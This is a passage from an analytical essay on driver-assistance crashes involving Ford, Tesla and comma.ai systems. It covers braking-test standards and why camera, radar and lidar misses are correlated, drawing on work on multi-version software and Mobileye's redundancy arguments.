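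The NTSB made six new recommendations, two of them to Ford. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use (drivers could switch it off) and allow less speeding, but not to improve the detection of stationary vehicles. In three others, it asked NHTSA to set requirements for driver monitoring, for recording what the automation does, and for notifying manufacturers of crashes. In the last, it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines, including maximum speeds that reflect what each system can do.

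The speed limit is the most interesting of these proposals because it does not require better detection. If a system can't reliably respond to a stopped car above 62 mph, its maker could restrict hands-free driving to lower speeds. That would make the feature much less appealing on American highways, which may be why no carmaker has been eager to do it.

NHTSA's inquiry covers about 129,000 Mach-Es and lists four crashes, including the two fatal ones. In September 2025, the head of Ford's safety office sent the agency amended answers to its latest questions (Frascaroli, 2025).

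### Teslas without radar

Teslas built without radar since 2021 offer another comparison. If one hit a crossing trailer, neither a radar filter nor a rule requiring two sensors to agree could have caused the crash.

A crash near Warrenton, Virginia, may be an example. On July 19, 2023, a Model Y travelling at 70 mph ran under a tractor-trailer that had pulled out of a truck stop on US 29, according to Law & Crime's *Tesla Autopilot discovered on just before deadly high-speed crash*. The Tesla's driver, Pablo Teodoro III, died. The Independent reported that investigators found from the car's data that Autopilot was on and the car was speeding. It was the third time since 2016 that a Tesla on Autopilot had run under a crossing trailer.

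It is unconfirmed whether this car had radar. Tesla has made the Model Y since the 2020 model year, some with radar and some without.

If the car in the Warrenton crash had no radar, the crash is evidence that removing radar, and with it the agreement rule, does not reliably prevent collisions with crossing trailers. It would not show that removing radar made the problem worse, because Teslas with radar crashed the same way at Williston and Delray Beach. If the car had radar, Warrenton is another crash like those two.

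A car that relies only on cameras has a clearer disadvantage in poor visibility. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving in such conditions, which include sun glare, dust and fog, according to Newsday. The agency is concerned that the system does not detect when its view has deteriorated and so does not warn the driver properly. Radar works in fog and dust, but it would help with a stopped vehicle only if the software did not discard the echo.

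### A device that drivers add themselves

Comma.ai sells a $999 device that owners mount on the windscreen and connect to their car's electronics. Its software, openpilot, steers the car and in some models also controls the speed. On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering about 30,000 devices. It concerns five crashes that killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The cars hit vehicles that were stopped or moving slowly.

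Nobody can attribute all five crashes to one sensor design without knowing which system controlled the brakes in each. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from a Chinese motoring publication, reports that the latest device, the Comma four, has only cameras. It also explains that in some cars openpilot only steers, while the factory cruise control still handles following distance and braking. Those cars may use the manufacturer's radar.

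It isn't certain that openpilot was driving in all five crashes. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* describes the system as "powered on or engaged" in each, and a device can be on without controlling the car.

Comma.ai publishes openpilot's code, so other programmers can release modified versions, known as forks. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, states that NHTSA suspects forks in some of the crashes, including at least one of the two fatal ones. That crash appears to be one in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 running a fork called FrogPilot hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died.

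The scene closely resembles those in NHTSA's investigation of Teslas at emergency scenes, although the car and the software came from different makers. A fork can change how a car responds to obstacles, so the crash may be weak evidence about comma.ai's own version.

Comma.ai warns that a stationary vehicle in the same lane can affect the performance of openpilot's cruise control, according to IT之家. The company also limits how hard openpilot can brake, which makes late detection more dangerous. For example, a car braking at 3.5 metres per second squared needs 140 metres to stop from 70 mph, compared with 61 metres under hard braking.

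### Would lidar help?

Lidar should remove the confusion that leads radar software to discard stopped vehicles. It times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the distance to many points, each in a known horizontal and vertical direction. If a lidar takes a measurement every 0.1 degrees, then at 120 metres a sign 5 metres above the sensor is 24 steps higher than an object level with the sensor, and the back of a truck is about 12 steps wide. The car could therefore distinguish the truck from the sign while the cruise control still had room to stop from 74 mph.

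Lidar also doesn't depend on an object's radial speed or on recognising what the object is, so it can detect the side of a trailer, a crushed barrier or an overturned truck simply as a solid surface in the car's way. Imaging radar offers some of the same benefit by measuring height, but in coarser detail. However, fog and heavy spray scatter lidar's laser light, and dark surfaces return less of it.

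There is little crash evidence on lidar. In 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride after the company's automated cars crashed in Dallas and Austin. Some of the crash videos show cars that did not slow or stop for slow or stopped vehicles. The investigation also covers how the cars respond to stationary objects that partly block a lane. Newsday wrote that automated vehicles other than Tesla's supplement their cameras with radar or lidar. If Avride's cars had lidar, it did not prevent these crashes.

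That would not be strong evidence against lidar. An automated car also has to predict what other vehicles will do and choose its own path, and it can make a mistake about an obstacle it has measured perfectly. The Avride crashes also included collisions during lane changes, which have little in common with driving into a parked fire truck at highway speed. For now, the argument that lidar would prevent crashes like Tesla's and Ford's is based on how lidar works rather than on crash statistics.

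### What braking tests require

The Mach-E performed well in the official braking tests of its time, all of which included a stopped vehicle. Those tests used much lower speeds than the speeds in the two crashes, according to NTSB figures.

| Test or standard | Highest speed towards a stationary vehicle | Requirement or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's ratings when Ford made the cars | 25 mph (40 km/h) | Emergency braking |
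| NHTSA's ratings when Ford made the cars | 45 mph (72 km/h) | Collision warning |
| IIHS, earlier test | 25 mph (40 km/h) | Emergency braking |
| IIHS, test published in April 2025 | 43 mph (69 km/h) | Collision warning and emergency braking |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph (80 km/h) | Collision warning and emergency braking |
| FMVSS 127 | 62 mph (100 km/h) | Avoid the collision |
| FMVSS 127 | 90 mph (145 km/h) | Apply the brakes |

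At 74.7 mph, the car in San Antonio had about nine times the kinetic energy it would have had at 25 mph, so it needed about nine times the distance to stop under the same braking. The IIHS's newer test goes up to only 43 mph, and the car needed about three times the distance to stop that it would have needed at that speed.

Euro NCAP's October 2025 test procedure for assisted driving includes cut-outs that reveal another vehicle two or three seconds before a collision. But the revealed vehicle is moving, and the test speed is at most 56 mph, according to the NTSB. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on the Mach-E.

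FMVSS 127 is the new federal standard for emergency braking. Most vehicles must comply by September 1, 2029, according to the NTSB's March 2026 report. At speeds up to 62 mph, a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle is stationary. Between 62 and 90 mph, the car only has to activate its emergency braking, and the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB says the requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

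A system that meets the lower requirement could still help a great deal at higher speeds. In an NTSB example, a car that brakes at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) has to start braking 146 feet (45 metres) before an obstacle to stop from 62 mph. If the car is travelling at 74 mph and starts braking at the same point, it hits the obstacle at about 39 mph. One study of rear-end collisions put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph. But this benefit isn't guaranteed, because a manufacturer could also meet the standard at 74 mph with a system that brakes much later.

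The standard applies to emergency braking and would not stop a carmaker from designing its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 62 mph, as Ford did. Emergency braking would then be the only automatic response to obstacles that the cruise control could have slowed for earlier.

The choice of targets leaves a larger gap, because the vehicle tests cover only rear-end situations, in which the car ahead is stopped, slower or braking. No test covers the side of a trailer crossing the road, as at Williston and Delray Beach, or a highway barrier, as at Mountain View. The fire truck at Culver City was a stopped vehicle in the lane, but it was much larger than the compact-car target in NHTSA's proposal and stood at an angle. A car could therefore pass every test and still fail to brake in situations like those in all four Tesla crashes.

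These tests should still lead to a real improvement. To pass at 62 mph, a car has to accept a stationary vehicle as a target from at least 45 metres away, without having detected it moving. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash did not accept the Elantra as a target until it was 15 metres away.

### Crash counts can't rank the designs

Four crashes among 129,222 Mach-Es is about one for every 32,000 cars, and five among 30,000 openpilot devices is one for every 6,000. These figures don't support the conclusion that openpilot is five times as dangerous. They cover different periods, and openpilot's owners, who bought the device specifically for driver assistance, may use it for far more of their driving. Some of the five cars may not even have been under openpilot's control.

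Ford and Tesla are also hard to compare. Ford told NHTSA that about 2.5 million of its vehicles had some form of partial automation, somewhat more than the number of cars in Tesla's 2023 recall. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes under NHTSA's rule for Level 2 systems, while Tesla had reported more than 1,000 by 2024. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in crash rates, but many Ford owners may rarely use the system, and Ford may not learn of every crash.

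Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted on an internet forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but its data programmes did not directly report airbag deployments. A maker that is automatically notified of more crashes will report more of them, even if its cars are as safe as other makers'.

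The same caution applies to self-driving cars. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, analysed 1,493 crashes in which Level 4 or 5 automation had been engaged shortly beforehand. Espeland stated that the figures were descriptive and supported no safety claims.

A more useful method is to compare similar cars with and without a feature. The IIHS did this for Nissan and BMW models, controlling for factors such as headlight quality and visibility. According to the NTSB's summary, cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than cars with only crash avoidance features such as emergency braking. However, that study compared levels of assistance, not types of sensor. Ranking sensor designs for this kind of crash would require knowing how many stopped vehicles each design encountered in its lane, at what speed and in what light, and how often the car braked in time without the driver's help.

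## How far the two sensors fail together, and what follows for safety arguments

If two sensors each miss one obstacle in a hundred and their misses are independent, both will miss only one obstacle in ten thousand. Claims that a second sensor makes a car far safer usually assume this independence. The assumption is doubtful for the camera and radar in the Tesla crashes, because some scenes, such as a trailer crossing the road, are hard for both.

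### Independent in each scene, correlated over all of them

Two misses are independent if one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both sensors miss is then the product of each sensor's probability of missing.

This can be true in every single scene and still be false for driving as a whole. Suppose a trailer is crossing the road 80 metres ahead. The camera misses it with some probability c and the radar with some probability r. Noise in one sensor has no effect on the other, so both miss it with probability c × r. But c and r change from scene to scene. Over all the scenes a car encounters, the probability that both sensors miss is the average of c × r, which equals

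P(both miss) = (average of c) × (average of r) + covariance of c and r

The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for the camera tend to be hard for the radar too, and negative if they tend to be easy for the radar. The product of the two sensors' average failure rates equals their joint failure rate only if the covariance is zero.

In an invented example, each sensor misses 0.1 per cent of obstacles in ordinary scenes. One scene in 1,000 is hard for both sensors, and each misses 90 per cent of obstacles in those scenes.

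| | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given sensor misses | 0.1% | 90% | 0.19% |
| Both sensors miss | 0.0001% | 81% | 0.081% |
| At least one sensor misses | 0.2% | 99% | 0.30% |

If the two sensors failed independently, each with a miss rate of 0.19 per cent, both would miss the same obstacle about 3.6 times in a million. They both miss 811 in a million, about 225 times as many, and 810 of those are in the hard scenes. Measuring each sensor separately would not reveal this problem, because each performs well on its own.

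The result depends on the same scenes being hard for both sensors. If one scene in 1,000 is hard only for the camera and another one in 1,000 is hard only for the radar, both sensors miss 2.8 obstacles in a million, slightly fewer than independence predicts. Tesla was describing this kind of difference when it said that radar gets through fog. But if only a tenth of each sensor's hard scenes are also hard for the other, both miss 84 in a million. Radar's advantage in fog can at best remove the 3.6 joint misses per million that independence predicts, while the overlap adds about 80.

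### What correlation does under each fusion rule

Under an either-sensor rule, the car fails to brake only when both sensors miss, so the 811 joint misses are its failures. Under the agreement rule, one miss is enough:

P(at least one misses) = average of c + average of r − P(both miss)

The camera's and radar's misses are negatively correlated, which slightly reduces the failures. In the example, the car fails to brake for 0.30 per cent of obstacles, compared with 0.38 per cent if the misses were independent.

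Correlated misses therefore did not cause the missed braking in cars with the agreement rule, which Tesla's first-generation cars used for emergency braking. But correlation limits what Tesla could have gained by switching to an either-sensor rule. In the example, the switch cuts failures from 2,987 to 811 per million, a factor of about 3.7. Someone who assumed independence would expect a factor of about a thousand. In the hard scenes, the switch lowers the failure rate only from 99 to 81 per cent.

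The same reasoning applies to false alarms, with the rules reversed. Under the agreement rule, the car brakes needlessly only if both sensors report an obstacle that isn't there, so the rule works well if their false alarms have different causes. This is plausible, because bridges cause false alarms in radar and shadows cause them in cameras, but it isn't certain, since a bridge can also cast a shadow across the road.

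The example also shows that a single crash proves little about whether both sensors missed. If an investigator knows only that an agreement-rule car failed to brake, the chance that both missed is 27 per cent. If the investigator also knows that the scene was hard for both sensors, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the increase doesn't depend on the exact values chosen. At Williston, the case for a double miss therefore depends mainly on evidence that crossing trailers are hard for each sensor to detect.

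### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To guard against bugs, some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification. Early proponents argued that teams working independently would produce programs that failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, proved that this doesn't follow. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write, and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of these programs that fail on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail with probability

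(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The formula applies to the invented example because each scene is equally difficult for both sensors.

Littlewood and Miller later allowed the two programs to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance then replaces the variance, as in the formula for the sensors, and it can be negative. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explained informally that what one developer finds hard, another may find easy, but they warned that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

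The best-known test of the assumption is an experiment from the 1980s, which Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program, which decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

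Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine also failed all of those tests. The Irvine program failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so if their failures had been independent, the two would almost never have failed together.

The students made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. Several had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. Because their programs differed in other ways, this error made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did.

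The experiment was controversial. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* complains that advocates of multi-version programming misrepresented the work. Knight and Leveson had carefully limited their conclusion to the problem they tested. Littlewood and colleagues point out that extra programs still helped, since groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

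A camera and a radar differ far more than two Pascal programs do, so their misses should be less correlated. But the camera and radar on Tesla's first-generation cars shared a specification, as the students' programs did. According to NHTSA, Tesla designed both subsystems to deal with front-to-rear collisions. A trailer crossing the road was outside that purpose for both. Differences in physics give little protection against a type of scene that the designers of both systems left out.

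### How strongly do real sensors' errors coincide?

Reliability engineers often summarise shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of one channel's failures whose cause also makes the other channel fail. In the invented example it is 811/1,899, or about 0.43. For duplicated hardware, engineers commonly assume values between about 0.01 and 0.1.

If the beta factor stays the same, making each sensor ten times as reliable makes the pair only about ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times expected if the sensors failed independently. To do better, engineers have to work on the scenes that are hard for both sensors.

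Measurements for cars are scarce. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector. They recorded which objects each detector found out of 187,544 labelled in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The last column of the table gives the product of the two miss rates.

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
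|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 30 to 50 m away | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Trucks | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 14.8% |

Overall, both detectors missed an object about 1.5 times as often as independence predicts. This factor is far below 225, but that is not reassuring, because miss rates this high limit how large it can be. Even if the camera had missed every object that the lidar missed, the factor would have been only 1.9. When the lidar detector missed a truck, the camera detector also missed it about 90 per cent of the time.

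Much of this overlap arose because many of the objects were far away or partly hidden, and no sensor can detect a car behind a bus. Cao and colleagues also tested the detectors on ordinary traffic, not specifically on stopped vehicles in the lane. They left radar for future work, so we can't take a beta factor for Tesla's sensors from their results. But the results do show that the misses of two sensors can be strongly correlated even when the sensors are based on different physics.

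Shared training data can add to the correlation. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation between the networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the networks always fail together. Training the two networks on different images lowered the correlation somewhat, but giving them different architectures made almost no difference. These networks all worked on one kind of image, so the errors of a camera and a radar should be less correlated. But the result is a reason for caution about methods like the one in Tesla's patent, in which radar measurements help to train the camera's network.

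Sensor errors can also become correlated after the measurements are taken. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that fusion software is often designed as if sensors degrade independently. This is reasonable when the sun blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected, but less so when a software fault freezes or delays the data before fusion. Wear inside a sensor can also combine with a disturbance outside it, and the result can look like ordinary clutter and escape checks designed for single faults.

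### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip in first-generation Teslas, makes the most developed argument for multiplying the miss rates. The argument is meant to make testing feasible. To show through road testing alone that its car makes fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours, a company would have to drive more than a billion hours and, in principle, start again after each major software change.

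Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed three sensing subsystems based on different technologies. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three do. For any two subsystems, they assume that

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses)

They call this approximate independence. The constant c is 1 for independent misses and larger for correlated ones. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, any two miss together with probability at most cp². There are three possible pairs, so the system misses with probability at most 3cp². False alarms add at most the same amount, which brings the bound on total error to 6cp².

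With c equal to 1, the system can meet a target of one error in a billion hours if each subsystem errs no more than about once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore estimate that testing needs on the order of 100,000 examples for each subsystem, instead of a billion for the whole system.

If the subsystems' errors are correlated, the saving depends on how c changes as the subsystems improve. If c stayed at 225, as in the invented example, each subsystem would need to reach about 1.2 million hours between errors. That would be hard to achieve, but it is still far less than a billion. But if engineers fix easy and hard scenes at the same rate, the beta factor stays at 0.43 and c grows as p shrinks. The bound then requires each subsystem to go about 2.6 billion hours between errors, and the saving disappears.

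The paper defends the assumption briefly, saying that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors". In its example of radar and camera, bad weather affects only the camera, and irrelevant metal objects affect only the radar.

Filtering out stationary returns can make the radar and camera fail together, even though the raw sensors' weaknesses look unrelated. The filtering turns some of the radar's false alarms into misses. These can include a crossing trailer, which a camera system trained on the backs of vehicles may also fail to recognise.

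Mobileye later reduced the design to two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the road, and Mobileye has tested cars that drive on either one alone. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, comparing the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. *True Redundancy* estimates that each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of testing, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensors' data early.

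Mobileye now omits the constant c from its public explanation and describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) also gives p² for two independent channels. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the channels are independent, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that building channels separately doesn't make them independent.

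Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what a small correlation does to the testing. For two subsystems with the same small miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Under their most favourable assumptions, testing a complete system directly takes 1.5 trillion labelled images, while testing two independent subsystems takes only 52 million. If the correlation between the subsystems is just 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion. A company could avoid needing that many images by showing that the correlation is even smaller, but they calculated that showing this would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli at NASA had reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't establish independence at the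 reliability such systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

This criticism applies much more to the claimed reduction in test mileage than to the design. Separate channels make it easier to tell which one missed an object, and the car can keep driving if one stops working. Adding lidar should also help in scenes like those of the Tesla crashes, so the channels in Mobileye's current pairing are probably much less likely to fail together than the camera and radar in the 2017 example.

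Recreating hard scenes on a test track can also reveal correlation with less driving than random road testing. In the invented example, a car has to encounter about 1,000 obstacles on the road to meet one in a hard scene, while ten track runs that recreated the hard scene would produce about eight joint misses. NHTSA's track tests with crossing vehicles used this method, but no results for each sensor have been published. However, engineers can only recreate scenes they have thought of.

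### When nothing is broken

Even if a radar's electronics break down only once in a million hours, its software can still discard every crossing trailer. Hardware failure rates don't include such failures because they count only broken parts. After the Williston crash, NHTSA identified no defect and concluded that the systems had performed as designed.

Eckhardt and Lee explained why multiplying failure probabilities had worked for hardware. Engineers assumed that components fail mainly by wearing out separately, and that they don't share design faults. Two radars may well wear out at independent times, but they would both discard the echo from the same trailer.

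ISO 26262, one of two international standards that divide the problem between them, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. It requires engineers who split a safety requirement between two components to show that the components are sufficiently independent, for instance by checking that one failed power supply can't disable both. But a camera and a radar with separate power supplies, processors and wiring could pass such an analysis and still both miss the trailer.

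ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Engineers who follow the standard look for scenarios that could lead to harm, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and reduce the risk from both the known and the unknown ones. Crossing traffic had been a known scenario since the braking project's 2011 report. The full standard was published in 2022, after all four crashes that the NTSB examined closely.

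A safety argument for two sensors therefore needs evidence that they rarely break at the same time and that they rarely miss the same obstacle. Evidence about hardware can show the first. To show the second, a manufacturer would have to report how often both sensors miss the same obstacle in each type of scene, since this can't be worked out from their average miss rates. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) makes the related point that engineers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

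### A contract between perception and planning

Engineers can make such an argument more precise by writing it as a contract between two parts of the software. Perception combines the sensors' data and reports what is on the road, and the planner chooses the car's speed and path. For braking, the contract could have four terms:

1. Perception guarantees to report every obstacle in the car's path while it is still at least a distance D away.
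2. The planner assumes that the path is clear for a distance D if perception has reported nothing.
3. The planner guarantees to stop the car before any obstacle that perception reports in time.
4. These terms apply only on listed types of road, at listed speeds and in listed conditions, and the car must recognise when it is outside them.

The distance depends on the car's speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, the deceleration a and a safety margin m:

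D = vt + v²/2a + m

With a delay of half a second, a margin of 5 metres and the 4.9 metres per second squared of braking available to Tesla's cruise control, D is 133 metres at 74 mph and 19 metres at 21 mph. Under the agreement rule, both sensors have to detect the obstacle before the car comes within that distance of it.

At Culver City, perception did not meet the first term. The Tesla was travelling at 21 mph when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, so perception should have detected the fire truck from at least 19 metres away, but it did so at about 7 metres.

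The planner then followed its rules and made the situation worse. Because it had received no report of the truck, it treated the road as clear and accelerated. By 29 mph, D had grown to 29 metres, so the car needed more warning just as the truck was getting closer. If the car had held its speed at 21 mph and detected the truck at the same distance, hard braking would have either stopped it just short of the truck or slowed it to a few miles per hour before impact.

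The second term is therefore the one to change. In a safer version, perception would report how far ahead it has confirmed the road to be clear, and the planner would not accelerate until that distance exceeded D. Getting this confirmation is hard at high speed, when D is long, but after a cut-out in slow traffic it might delay the car by only a second or two.

The fourth term failed too. NHTSA listed cut-outs and crossing traffic among the situations that the Level 1 and Level 2 technology of the time could not handle. Carmakers warned drivers about these situations in their manuals, but the planner did not account for them and still treated the road as clear when no object was reported.

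Contracts of this kind also have to allow for correlation between missed detections over time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped one. The moving car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each detection had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, 14 misses in a row would almost never happen. But consecutive images of the stopped car are nearly identical, so a detector that fails on one is likely to fail on the next.

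### The driver as a third channel

In a Level 2 car, the driver has to handle everything the system is not designed to handle. In principle the driver is an excellent third channel, because people easily recognise trailers, barriers and fire trucks. Scenes that are hard for the two sensors are mostly easy for an attentive person, so the covariance between the driver's misses and the sensors' misses should be low or even negative.

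In practice, the driver's attention depends on the system. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a car fails to respond to 1 per cent of obstacles, and its driver, who has learned to expect this, misses 5 per cent of those. The car then hits 5 obstacles in 10,000. An improved system fails to respond to only 0.3 per cent, but the driver now trusts it and misses 20 per cent of those. The car then hits 6 in 10,000, even though the system fails less than a third as often.

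The strength of this effect in real drivers is uncertain. NHTSA's report on Williston cites a General Motors study of drivers using cruise control with automatic steering. Drivers whose cars kept perfectly to the centre of the lane may have looked away from the road for long periods more often than those whose cars steered imperfectly. This fits the theory, but the difference was small and the study varied the steering, not the braking.

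Short lapses of attention also matter. In the General Motors study, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. NHTSA found that most of the Autopilot crashes it reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds, so an ordinary glance could use up most of the time the driver had.

A distracted driver also depends on the sensors more directly, because he or she may rely on the collision warning as a signal to look up. The warning comes from the same camera and radar as the braking, so if they miss the obstacle, the car neither brakes nor warns the driver. The sensors' misses are then a common cause of failure that also disables the third channel, the driver.

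A camera that watches the driver's eyes can break this link, because it doesn't need to detect the obstacle. It can prompt the driver to look up before anything appears in the lane, including in scenes that nobody has thought to test.
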